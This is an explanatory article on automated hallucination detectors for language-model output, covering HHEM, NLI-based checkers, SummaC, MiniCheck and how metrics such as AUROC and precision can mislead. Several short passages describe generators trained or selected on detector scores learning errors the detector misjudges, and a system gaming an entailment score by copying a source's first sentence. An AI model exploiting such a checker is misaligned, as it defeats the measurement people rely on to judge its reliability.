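# Measuring hallucination with learned classifiers instead of human annotators

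## What is a hallucination detector, and what does it replace?

In research on language models, a hallucination is generated text that is false or that its source does not support. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), covers both cases by defining hallucination as fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks support from outside evidence. A hallucination detector is a trained model that scores text for hallucination in place of a human judge. The language model that produced the text is called the generator. Researchers and companies use detectors because human readers are slow and expensive, and some published hallucination rates are based only on a detector's labels.

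Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, makes a detector called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). It scores a text from 0, for no support in the source, to 1, for full support. *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara's announcement of a new version, includes an example in which the source passage describes the film *Boyhood* but names no director or writer. The summary repeats the plot and adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. Vectara's staff judged the summary "clearly a hallucination". The oldest open version of HHEM gave it 0.9788 and the new version gave it 0.2576, so with a cut-off at 0.5, only the new version flags it. Vectara picked the example to advertise an upgrade, so it doesn't show how often either version errs.

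### Unsupported text and false text

A reader can reach Vectara's verdict on the *Boyhood* summary by comparing two paragraphs, without knowing anything about cinema. This comparison tests faithfulness, which means that every claim in a text has support in a given source. Factual correctness is a separate property, which means that the claims are true of the world, whatever the source says. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction between adherence to the input and absolute correctness.

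An output can be true but unfaithful to its source, or faithful but false. The documentation page for the open version of the detector, Vectara's *Hallucination Evaluation Model*, pairs the source "The capital of France is Berlin" with the output "The capital of France is Paris". The output is true, but Vectara counts it as a hallucination because the source does not support it, and HHEM-2.1-Open scores it at 0.0111. If the output had repeated that the capital is Berlin, it would have been faithful but false, and a perfect faithfulness detector would have passed it. Such a detector would also pass an error from a company's archive every time a generator repeated it.

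The choice between the two definitions can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by machine systems and some by the journalists themselves. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. Journalists add background they know, and the team presumed these additions were true. The journalists' summaries therefore have a hallucination rate of about three in four when tested for faithfulness, but presumably close to zero when tested for truth.

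The gap was narrower for the machine summaries. The best system, which was pretrained on a large body of general text, produced unfaithful summaries 73.1% of the time, or 65.3% if true additions count as acceptable. So 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true, compared with 2.6% for an older system without pretraining. The gap is probably wider still for generators with more background knowledge.

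Researchers disagree on whether it is a fault for a summary to add a true statement that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept such an addition if it improves the summary, but Vectara's definition does not allow it. In the counts that follow, "hallucinated" means unsupported by the source.

### What human annotation involves

A human label is an annotator's judgment of a text. To make these labels reliable, Maynez and colleagues trained fluent English speakers and ran two pilot studies with them on documents kept out of the final set. The researchers instructed annotators to judge only hallucination and ignore the quality of the writing. For each summary, an annotator marked the unsupported words and noted whether those words misrepresented something in the article (an intrinsic hallucination) or added something from outside it (an extrinsic one).

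Three people judged the faithfulness of each of 2,500 summaries, which makes 7,500 judgements. Three annotators then checked whether the hallucinations marked in 1,869 of those summaries were true, looking for evidence in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google. That added 5,607 judgements. Both rounds covered the same 500 articles. The full test set holds 11,334 articles, and the team called annotating it unfeasible because of the size and the cost. With five summaries per article and three readers per summary, the faithfulness round alone would have taken 170,010 judgements.

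Annotators also disagree, so a project needs a way to settle disagreements, such as a senior reader who decides or a rule for combining votes. For their headline rates, Maynez and colleagues counted a word as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked it. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten annotated machine summaries each. They gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. FaithBench originally used the most severe label from any annotator, which can only make the verdict on a summary harsher.

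Even a careful annotation project labels only one fixed set of texts, and new generators keep arriving. In the notes to its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a public ranking of generators by hallucination rate, Vectara says it uses a model because a large crowdsourced evaluation would be a one-time effort, would be out of date on publication, and could not be rerun by other people on their own systems. The original ranking, introduced in Vectara's *Cut the Bull*, used about a thousand documents, and by 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 generators. A thousand summaries from each of 130 generators would be 130,000 texts, 52 times as many as the annotators of the BBC summaries read.

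### Detectors and LLM judges

Many detectors build on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The source is the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis. Tamber and colleagues explain that developers took this route early on because they had few large sets of human hallucination labels to train with. The order of the two texts matters. With "I am in California" as the premise, HHEM-2.1-Open scores "I am in United States" at 0.6474. When the sentences are swapped, the score drops to 0.1290, because someone in the United States may not be in California.

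Detectors still depend on human labels. Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential, but the training data for HHEM-2.1-Open included part of RAGTruth, a collection of machine responses in which annotators had marked the hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman list the need for high-quality annotated data as the main weakness of learned detectors. Measuring a detector's error rate also requires human labels. The detector replaces the human reading of each new text, but it relies on judgments people made earlier about other texts, often from other generators.

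The main alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model that is prompted to do the task without special training for it. The judge is usually given two pieces of text and asked whether the first is evidence for the second. Vectara's *HHEM v2* describes this set-up and calls such judges slow, expensive and often inaccurate. Vectara reports that RAGAS, a tool that splits a text into claims and has a language model verify them, could take 35 seconds with GPT-4 on a source of 4,096 tokens (word pieces), compared with 0.6 seconds for HHEM-2.1 on a consumer graphics card.

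The complaint about accuracy has held up less well, and Vectara sells the competing product. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work for Vectara, tested both kinds of system on four datasets. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels more closely on average than HHEM-2.1-Open did. The detector is tiny by comparison, though, and it beat some of the smaller language models.

### From a score to a verdict

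A score becomes a verdict only with a threshold, the cut-off that separates a flag from a pass. On its leaderboard Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination, and Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* uses the same value to compare two versions of HHEM. The California sentence, at 0.6474, passes. If a cautious user moved the threshold up to 0.7, the detector would flag it, although the inference is sound. On a scale where high scores mean support, a higher threshold catches more hallucinations and raises more false alarms. (AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated text gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, involves no threshold.)

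Every verdict then falls into one of four groups, since the detector can flag or miss a hallucinated text and can pass or wrongly flag a clean one. The table below shows the number of texts in each group for HHEM-2.1-Open on the summaries in RAGTruth. The numbers come from Vectara's published results, scaled to a total of 100 texts and rounded to whole numbers.

| Human label | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
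|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 7 (caught) | 16 (missed) | 23 |
| Clean | 2 (false alarms) | 75 (correct passes) | 77 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated texts that the detector flags: 7 / 23, or about 30%. Many papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of clean texts that the detector passes: 75 / 77, or about 97%.
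- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity: here about 64%.

Averaging sensitivity and specificity keeps a program from scoring well just by passing every text. Such a program would be right on 77% of the texts in this set, but its sensitivity would be 0% and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for coin-tossing.

Nearly all the errors behind this 64% balanced accuracy are missed hallucinations, though a very different mixture of errors could give the same figure. FaithJudge, an LLM judge that Tamber and colleagues built, performs more evenly on the hallucinated and clean summaries in FaithBench. It flagged 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and passed 176 of 203 clean ones, which gives a sensitivity of 81%, a specificity of 87% and a balanced accuracy of 84%. The two results come from different texts, so the gap between them doesn't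 measure how much better FaithJudge is. FaithJudge also uses information that an ordinary detector lacks, because its prompt includes other summaries of the same article with their human annotations.

### Three uses of a detector

People use detectors to flag individual outputs, estimate how often a generator hallucinates, and provide a signal for training a generator or choosing among its outputs. The errors in the table matter differently for each use.

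Vectara's platform returns an HHEM score with every query, and a developer can use the score to warn readers about an answer or hold it back. Seven of the nine flags in the table are correct, so a person who checks flagged summaries wastes little time. But the 16 hallucinated summaries that the detector missed reach readers with no warning. The detector may well be useful as an extra prompt to double-check a news digest, but a hospital would be making a serious mistake if it treated every unflagged summary as safe.

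For its leaderboard, Vectara estimates each generator's hallucination rate by asking it to summarise the same set of articles, scoring the summaries with HHEM, and reporting the share that fall below the threshold. On the texts in the table, this procedure gives a rate of 9%, while the annotators found 23%. The detector understates the rate by more than half, even though most of its flags are correct.

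A detector can also get the overall rate right while misjudging many individual texts. If it misses ten of the 23 hallucinated texts and raises ten false alarms, it still flags 23 texts, so its estimated rate is exactly right even though ten of its flags are wrong. The accuracy of the rate depends on how far misses and false alarms cancel out, but that doesn't help someone judging a single flagged summary. Ranking generators is harder still, because the errors have to distort every generator's rate in a similar way. When Tamber and colleagues compared the HHEM leaderboard's ranking of ten generators with the ranking from human labels, 16 of the 45 pairs were in the opposite order.

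A hallucination detector's score can be used to select a system's output or to train the system. Maynez and colleagues generated a summary of each article with each of four systems, then kept the one that an NLI classifier rated most likely to be entailed by the article. Annotators judged 31.5% of the selected summaries faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. The selected summaries overlapped less with the journalists' own wording, partly because three of the four systems were already weaker on that measure. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes rewarding a summariser for factuality during training.

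A detector can be good at flagging hallucinations and still be poor for choosing among outputs, because picking the highest score favors errors that the detector wrongly scores highly. Suppose that one candidate summary in a hundred contains a kind of error that the detector scores above any error-free text. A user who generates one summary has a 1% chance of getting that error, while a user who generates 100 and keeps the one with the top score has a 63% chance. Training a generator on the detector's scores can make the problem worse, since a generator rewarded for the error may learn to produce it more often.

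Text that is faithful but of little use can also score highly. Maynez and colleagues warned that an entailment score is easy to game, because a document always entails its own first sentence. A system that copied out that sentence would get full marks for faithfulness without summarising the document.

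## How does a classifier decide that a text is hallucinated?

Most trained detectors are neural networks that take the source and the output together as input and return a number. Developers start with a network pretrained on general text and train it further on labelled pairs of texts, a step called fine-tuning. The choice of pairs largely determines which hallucinations the detector catches. The simplest detectors use pairs from NLI datasets and no hallucination labels.

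### From two texts to one score

With the source as premise and the output as hypothesis, an NLI detector computes a raw number for each of three classes: entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither of the two). A function called softmax then turns the raw numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. It divides the exponential of each number by the sum of all three exponentials:

P(entailment) = exp(E) / [exp(E) + exp(N) + exp(C)]

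E, N and C are the raw scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction. If they are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The detector still has to return one score, usually the probability of entailment. This groups neutral text with contradicted text, which suits a test of faithfulness because text can be unsupported without contradicting its source, as in the summary that named the director of *Boyhood*. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tried every combination of the three probabilities. With their best NLI model, entailment alone gave a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 74.0% for all three together.

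A natural language inference (NLI) detector works best when the output is a full statement. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested one on answers to questions. Its false alarms were bare answers such as "Queen Margrethe II" and "two", which give the network little to compare with the source. Its misses were fluent, made-up claims such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama".

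### Why early NLI models did badly on summaries

By 2019 NLI models were close to human accuracy on their own test sets, but this did not guarantee that they could detect hallucinations. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) tested five of them on 107 news articles. Each model chose among five summaries of an article, at least one of which crowdworkers had judged correct and at least one incorrect. The summariser's own first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time. Choosing with BERT, the newest of the five models, reduced this to 28.0%. Choosing with decomposable attention, an older model, raised it to 51.4%, about the same as choosing at random, although that model scored 86.4% on its NLI test set.

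The team then tried one of the middling models on 100 new articles, because BERT was not available to them at that point. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. The model had replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and done the reverse 14 times. A difference of three summaries is weak evidence that the method does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit either. (Maynez and colleagues got a modest gain from a similar selection a year later.)

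Falke and colleagues suggested that the models transferred poorly partly because their training pairs did not resemble news. SNLI, one of the two NLI datasets used to train these models, consists of sentences about image captions. The researchers also suggested that NLI models rely on word overlap. For example, one article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A summariser turned this into "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Nearly every word comes from the source, and all five models put the probability of entailment at 96% or higher.

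### Comparing sentence with sentence

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the failure to length. NLI datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, while a summary checker has to handle a whole article. In their opening example, an NLI model given a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary together produced an entailment probability of 0.91. When they ran each pair of sentences separately, the third summary sentence never scored above 0.04 against any sentence in the document.

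Their method, SummaC, therefore splits both texts into sentences and scores each source sentence against each summary sentence. For each summary sentence it keeps the best score, since one supporting sentence in the source is enough. It then combines the best scores into a single number for the summary. The table below shows a small example with invented texts and scores, with source sentences in the rows and summary sentences in the columns.

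| | "The council has approved the bridge." | "It will open next year." |
|---|---|---|
| "Councillors voted on Monday to build the bridge." | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| "Work starts in June." | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| "The mayor expects it to cost £4 million." | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Best score | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The mean of the two best scores is 0.625, so the summary passes a threshold of 0.5 even though the source gives no opening date. The minimum is 0.30, so a detector that uses the minimum would flag the summary.

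A higher threshold on the mean score would catch this error, but the right threshold depends on the length of the summary. A single unsupported sentence lowers the mean less in a longer summary, so it is more likely to be missed. If supported sentences score 0.98 and one unsupported sentence scores 0.04, the mean is 0.51 for a two-sentence summary and 0.89 for a ten-sentence one.

Averaging the sentence scores has mostly worked better in tests than taking the minimum, even though one unsupported sentence is enough to make a summary unfaithful. Laban and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 72.1% with the mean and 68.8% with the minimum. Faujdar and Kadvani found an AUROC of 0.683 with the mean and 0.633 with the minimum, though the minimum did better on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The mean probably does better because it dilutes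 scoring errors, whereas under the minimum a single sentence wrongly given a low score can get a faithful summary flagged.

A good part of SummaC's improvement came from better NLI models, not only from splitting texts into sentences. Falke and colleagues had already taken each summary sentence's highest score against any source sentence and averaged these scores, with poor results. When Laban and colleagues used the decomposable attention model in SummaC, balanced accuracy was only 56.9%. With a model trained on MultiNLI, a general NLI dataset, splitting raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With their best model, which was also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims paired with slightly different versions of the evidence, balanced accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting.

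A second version of SummaC gained a little more, reaching the 74.4% mentioned above. It sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and uses a small trained layer to turn the bins into one number, so the result depends less on a single extreme score.

Scoring pairs also takes more computation. A 33-sentence article with a three-sentence summary needs 99 runs of the NLI model instead of one. A summary sentence that combines facts from two source sentences may also be scored as unsupported by each of them, although the two together support it.

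### What different training sets leave out

Other developers train the network directly on supported and unsupported text. Human-labeled examples of real errors are scarce, and most existing datasets are meant for testing rather than training, according to *MiniCheck* (2024). Developers work around this shortage in several ways, each with its own limitations.

FactCC, a detector from 2020, trains on sentences that a program has corrupted. The program negates a sentence or swaps a name, number or pronoun, and labels the result inconsistent. For consistent examples, it paraphrases a sentence by machine translation. This produced a million training pairs without annotators. But *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) points out that rules can hardly simulate every type of error. None of FactCC's rules is designed to drop an "if", which one summariser did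 in the study by Falke and colleagues. The source text said that new police cadets could be taking certain courses if a judge approved the training materials, but the summary said that the judge had approved them.

FactCC also fails on summaries that reword the source heavily, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). Laban and colleagues found that FactCC's balanced accuracy fell from 75.9% on its own test set to 59.4% on FRANK, a set of summaries with a wider range of errors.

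TrueTeacher, a method Google researchers published in 2023, uses a large language model to label summaries written by language models, then trains a smaller classifier on those labels. The errors are more realistic than FactCC's, but the classifier also learns the large model's mistakes. If the large model regularly misses cases where a summary drops an "if" from the source, those summaries are labeled as correct, and adding more examples labeled the same way won't help.

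AlignScore uses existing datasets for tasks such as NLI, paraphrase detection and question answering to train one model to judge whether the information in one text is present in another. The model has 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on 4.7 million examples. Few of these seem to require combining facts from several sentences. When the MiniCheck team trained AlignScore's model on 14,000 more examples that were built to require this, its average balanced accuracy on ten human-labelled datasets rose from 70.4% to 72.7%.

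**Hard cases written to order.** Those 14,000 examples are the core of MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters in its largest version. Half of them come from this procedure:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim that a person wrote into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences, and the pair gets the label "supported".
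4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. If a further check by GPT-4 finds that the fact no longer follows, the pair gets the label "unsupported".

The same claim now appears with two nearly identical documents and opposite labels, so the classifier can no longer rely much on word overlap. The other half of the examples start from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, a program deletes sentences from the passage one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary still have support.

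The careful construction of the synthetic examples seems to matter. Without them, the largest MiniCheck model's average balanced accuracy dropped from 74.7% to 59.9%. A detector trained on simpler data, news summaries into which GPT-4 had inserted errors, did worse than chance on test examples from the four-step procedure.

The labels are noisy, however. Three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched the agreed verdict 80% of the time for one half of the data and 78% for the other, while the individual researchers averaged 85% and 88%. Many of the disputed cases were hard for people too. For example, one claim was that a woman had married in Spean Bridge, but the document stated only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

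MiniCheck's training documents are all in English and average fewer than 200 words, so the model is trained on little evidence that lies several pages apart.

In RAGTruth, human annotators marked the errors in responses from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. Vectara used some of these annotated responses to train HHEM. A detector trained on them learns to recognize the errors of models from 2023, and newer models may make different ones. Vectara describes the hallucinations in RAGTruth as mostly clear factual errors or baseless additions, while those in TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries, include slight shifts of meaning and opinions reported as facts. Training on RAGTruth alone would give a detector few examples of these subtler errors.

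Fine-tuning on examples from the task itself can beat more elaborate methods. SciHal was a 2025 competition to detect hallucinations in answers to scientific questions. For their entry, described in *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) took DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier already trained on five NLI datasets, and fine-tuned it on the competition's examples to label answers as entailment, contradiction or unverifiable. It got the highest F1 on the public leaderboard and outperformed both prompted language models and a pipeline that fed NLI probabilities into a second classifier. The result is weak evidence about performance on news or dialogue, because the model was fine-tuned on the same kind of answer that the competition tested.

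### What is public about HHEM

Vectara's HHEM is also a fine-tuned classifier. It has had several versions, which differ enough that their scores are hard to compare.

| | HHEM-1.0 | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Open | Open | Only through Vectara's platform |
| Base network | DeBERTa-v3-base | FLAN-T5-base | Not disclosed |
| Languages | English | English | 11 |
| Input limit | 512 tokens | None stated | None stated |
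| Known training data | Five public datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI | Part of RAGTruth | None |

HHEM-2.1-Open is a small model, with about 110 million parameters according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, the documentation for a converted copy. The size of Vectara's download, 439 megabytes, is consistent with that count, since each parameter takes up four bytes. Vectara says the model needs less than 600 megabytes of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to score 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor.

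The model's input is a fixed instruction to determine whether the hypothesis (the text being checked) is true given the premise (its source), followed by the two texts. The model has two output classes, "hallucinated" and "consistent", and the published score is the probability of "consistent". Because contradiction has no separate class, the score doesn't distinguish a text that conflicts with its source from one that only adds to it.

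Vectara's secrecy about the training data matters for testing, because a detector may do unusually well on a dataset that resembles its training data. Vectara tagged the first version with the names of its public training datasets, but the current page for the open model lists none. The public leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, which is even more closed.

Even careful readers can confuse the versions of HHEM. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes HHEM as built on DeBERTa-v3-base, which was true of the first version, but its reference leads to the FLAN-T5 model, and it mentions support for several languages, which only the commercial versions have. If a paper reports an "HHEM score" without a version number, readers can't tell which model produced it.

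### Long sources and scattered evidence

A detector with no stated limit on input length may still work better at some lengths than others. HHEM-2.1-Open builds on a network trained mostly on short texts, and Vectara compared it with the commercial model on shorter and longer sources. On interview transcripts, the open model's sensitivity was 53% for sources under 4,608 characters and 33% for longer ones. On meeting transcripts, it rose from 35% for the shorter sources to 67% for the longer ones. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and the mix of errors probably also differed between the two groups.

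Faujdar and Kadvani isolated the effect of length more cleanly by giving one NLI model different amounts of the same sources. They tested it on 2,000 summaries from HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated versions. The source documents had a median length of 3,458 characters. With only the first 400 characters of the source, the AUROC was 0.507, no better than chance. It rose to 0.567 with 800 characters and 0.629 with 1,600, then fell to 0.577 with 3,200. With 3,200 characters, the typical input was 629 tokens, more than the 512 that the model's configuration allows for.

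Truncating the source removes evidence the detector needs, and exceeding the configured length makes its judgements worse. The solution was to split the source into 800-character chunks and score each summary sentence against every chunk, as SummaC does with sentences. This gave the AUROC of 0.683 mentioned earlier but required about twenty times as many NLI runs. The gain was measured on a single sample of synthetic errors, without confidence intervals, so its exact size is uncertain.

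Splitting works less well when the evidence for a claim is spread out. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview about what airlines can control. One speaker says airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labour problems. Another replies that he understands about the weather but that the airlines should sort out their labour problems. A generated summary states that airlines consider both factors beyond their control "but experts disagree". The summary is wrong about the weather, and a detector can only catch the error by checking it against both speakers' remarks together.

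Larger chunks keep more of the conversation together but reach the length limit sooner. MiniCheck's training on paired sentences addresses part of the problem, but the paper acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't test evidence that is far apart in a document or spread across several documents.

### Checking claim by claim

A sentence can contain several claims, only one of which is wrong. Some systems therefore split the output into single claims, check each against the source, and pass the text only if every claim passes. The user can then see which claim failed.

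Splitting sentences into separate facts is less certain to improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* tested eight detectors on both whole and split sentences, using datasets where a sentence typically contained two to four facts. With splitting, average balanced accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for AlignScore and 0.3 for GPT-4, but fell by 1.4 for the largest MiniCheck model. Splitting also nearly doubled the cost of checking about 13,000 examples with GPT-4, from $107 to $212.

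A claim can be hard to check once a program has taken it out of context. To check "It will open next year", for example, the reader needs to know what "it" is. The MiniCheck paper used GPT-4 to rewrite such sentences to stand alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. None of the detectors improved on average, perhaps because the source documents made most of the missing references easy to guess.

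Small error rates per claim can add up to a large one for the whole text. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 98% for a single claim, so it wrongly flags one supported claim in fifty. If the errors are independent, the probability that a text of n supported claims gets no flags is 0.98^n. For 20 claims this is about 67%, so about a third of such texts are wrongly flagged.

Texts of this length are common. *MiniCheck* cites a set of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 separate facts. At 98% specificity per claim, a completely faithful biography would pass 59% of the time if it had 26 facts and 44% of the time if it had 41. To pass 95% of faithful texts with 20 claims, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.7% per claim.

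Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic. A detector that does poorly on a particular source will often make several errors on the same text, so fewer clean texts are affected. If the errors always occurred together, 98% of clean texts would pass. The true pass rate for clean 20-claim texts is probably between 67% and 98%, and measuring it requires testing the detector on whole texts.

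The same arithmetic makes the detector look more sensitive than it is. If it catches 70% of hallucinated claims and its errors are independent, it will flag a text with 19 supported claims and one hallucinated claim about 80% of the time. The extra ten points come from texts in which it missed the hallucination and flagged a supported claim instead. The verdict on these texts is correct, but a person who checks only the flagged claim will find nothing wrong with it.

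Conversely, searching several documents for support makes a checker more likely to accept an unsupported fact. In the biographies, a checker compares each fact with five documents and accepts the fact if it finds support in any of them. If a single comparison wrongly finds support 2% of the time, at least one of five independent comparisons will do so nearly 10% of the time. SummaC's rule of keeping the best score has the same weakness, because a longer source gives more chances for a false match.

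### Scoring individual words

Some recent detectors score every token. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that the retrieved documents should influence a supported token more strongly than a hallucinated one. It measures this influence inside the language model instead of comparing finished texts.

Measuring only the documents' direct influence on each token would raise false alarms, because the evidence often reaches a token through earlier words. Once an answer has given a person's full name, for example, a later mention of the surname depends more on the answer than on the document. CORTEX therefore also tracks how information from the documents passes through the preceding tokens. Because hallucinated tokens tend to come in runs, a final smoothing step discounts isolated flags. The method improved token-level detection on two benchmarks and three language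 models.

*RAGognizer* (2026) describes a detector that is part of the language model. The detector is a small output layer that scores each token and is trained together with the rest of the model. On three question-answering datasets, it had the highest average token-level AUROC of the methods tested, including ones that attach a detector to a model that has already been trained.

Scores for individual tokens help a reader find the suspect words in a long answer. But judging the whole text requires another rule for combining the scores, with the same risk of compounding errors. Both methods also need access to a language model's internals, which companies don't provide when they offer their models only through an online service. A ranking that includes such models still has to use a detector that works from the text alone.

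## What do accuracy and AUROC establish about a detector?

The simplest measure of a detector is accuracy, the share of texts on which its verdict agrees with the human label. Accuracy is misleading when hallucinations are rare. If 5% of the texts are hallucinated, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, and so does AUROC, the primary measure in recent benchmarks such as *OpenHalDet* (2026). But neither shows everything a user needs to know before relying on a detector, such as what share of its flags will be correct.

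### One detector at two base rates

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The table shows its results on 1,000 texts at base rates of 5% and 40%.

| | 5% hallucinated | 40% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated texts caught | 40 of 50 | 320 of 400 |
| False alarms on clean texts | 95 of 950 | 60 of 600 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 86% |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 95% | 60% |
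| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 84% |
| Share of passed texts that are hallucinated | 1% | 13% |

At the 5% base rate, the detector catches four in five hallucinations but is less accurate than a program that flags nothing. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the base rate, so here specificity gets 95% of the weight.

The share of flags that are correct, which many papers call precision, changes even more. Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, give the general formula. With b as the base rate, it is:

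precision = b × sensitivity / [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]

When 5% of texts are hallucinated, precision is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. Most flags are false alarms because there are 19 clean texts for every hallucinated one. A developer who tested the detector on the set with 40% hallucinated texts and then used it on a more reliable generator would see precision fall sharply, even though the detector hadn't changed.

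Base rates vary this much in practice. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report in *Grounding Probes* that 9.3% of GPT-4's responses in RAGTruth's test set are hallucinated, compared with 55.8% of Mistral 7B's. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, found a 37-fold difference in base rates across three subject areas, though the study covered only 600 responses from compact models.

This makes F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, hard to compare across datasets. For the detector in the table, F1 falls from 0.82 at the 40% base rate to 0.43 at 5%. A detector can also get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. Faujdar and Kadvani tested BERTScore, a measure of word similarity, on summaries. Its AUROC was 0.469, slightly worse than chance, but its F1 was 0.658, the highest of the five methods. It had flagged 99% of the hallucinated summaries and nearly all the clean ones too. About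 half the summaries were hallucinated, so flagging every summary would have given an F1 of about 0.67.

### AUROC measures ranking

AUROC uses the detector's scores rather than its verdicts. For example, a detector might give two hallucinated texts suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean texts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (For HHEM, the suspicion score would be 1 minus the published score.) These texts form six pairs of one hallucinated and one clean text. The hallucinated text has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

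AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the detector flags nothing. As the threshold loosens, the curve steps up whenever the detector flags a hallucinated text and steps right whenever it flags a clean one. It ends at the top right, where the detector flags everything. In the example, the curve rises to 1/2, moves right to 1/3, rises to 1 and then runs along the top. The area under it is again 5/6.

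Each axis of the ROC curve is calculated from only one class of text, so changing the base rate alone doesn't move the curve. This is the main reason to prefer AUROC to accuracy for comparing detectors.

A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% fix only one point on the curve, so working out an AUROC from them requires an assumption about the rest. A common one is that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, with equal variance. In that case:

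AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A specificity of 90% puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the clean average, and a sensitivity of 80% puts it 0.84 below the hallucinated average. So d is about 2.12 and the AUROC is about 0.93. Despite this high AUROC, 70% of the detector's flags are wrong at the 5% base rate.

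### What a high AUROC leaves open

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag anything. A published AUROC therefore doesn't show where to set the threshold or how well any particular threshold works.

AUROC also averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that nobody would accept. If a news site can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean articles, the detector from the table would need a stricter threshold and would catch 42% of hallucinations under the equal-variance assumption. If the hallucinated texts' scores were half as spread out as the clean texts' scores, a detector with the same AUROC of 0.93 would catch only 10%. If they were twice as spread out, it would catch 70%. Anyone who needs few false alarms therefore needs to know the sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm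 rate, which AUROC alone can't provide.

Nor does a high AUROC establish what the detector has recognised. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, built a baseline that only compares the wording of hallucinated and reference answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval's made-to-order hallucinations, but only about 0.50 on two datasets of freely generated responses. Faujdar and Kadvani's results on HaluEval's question-answering task point the same way. Simply treating greater word overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination gave an AUROC of 0.817, because the made-up answers were written to sound plausible and on topic. That rule would probably backfire on a generator that hallucinates by adding outside material. (Whether the human labels themselves are valid is a separate problem that no score against them can settle.)

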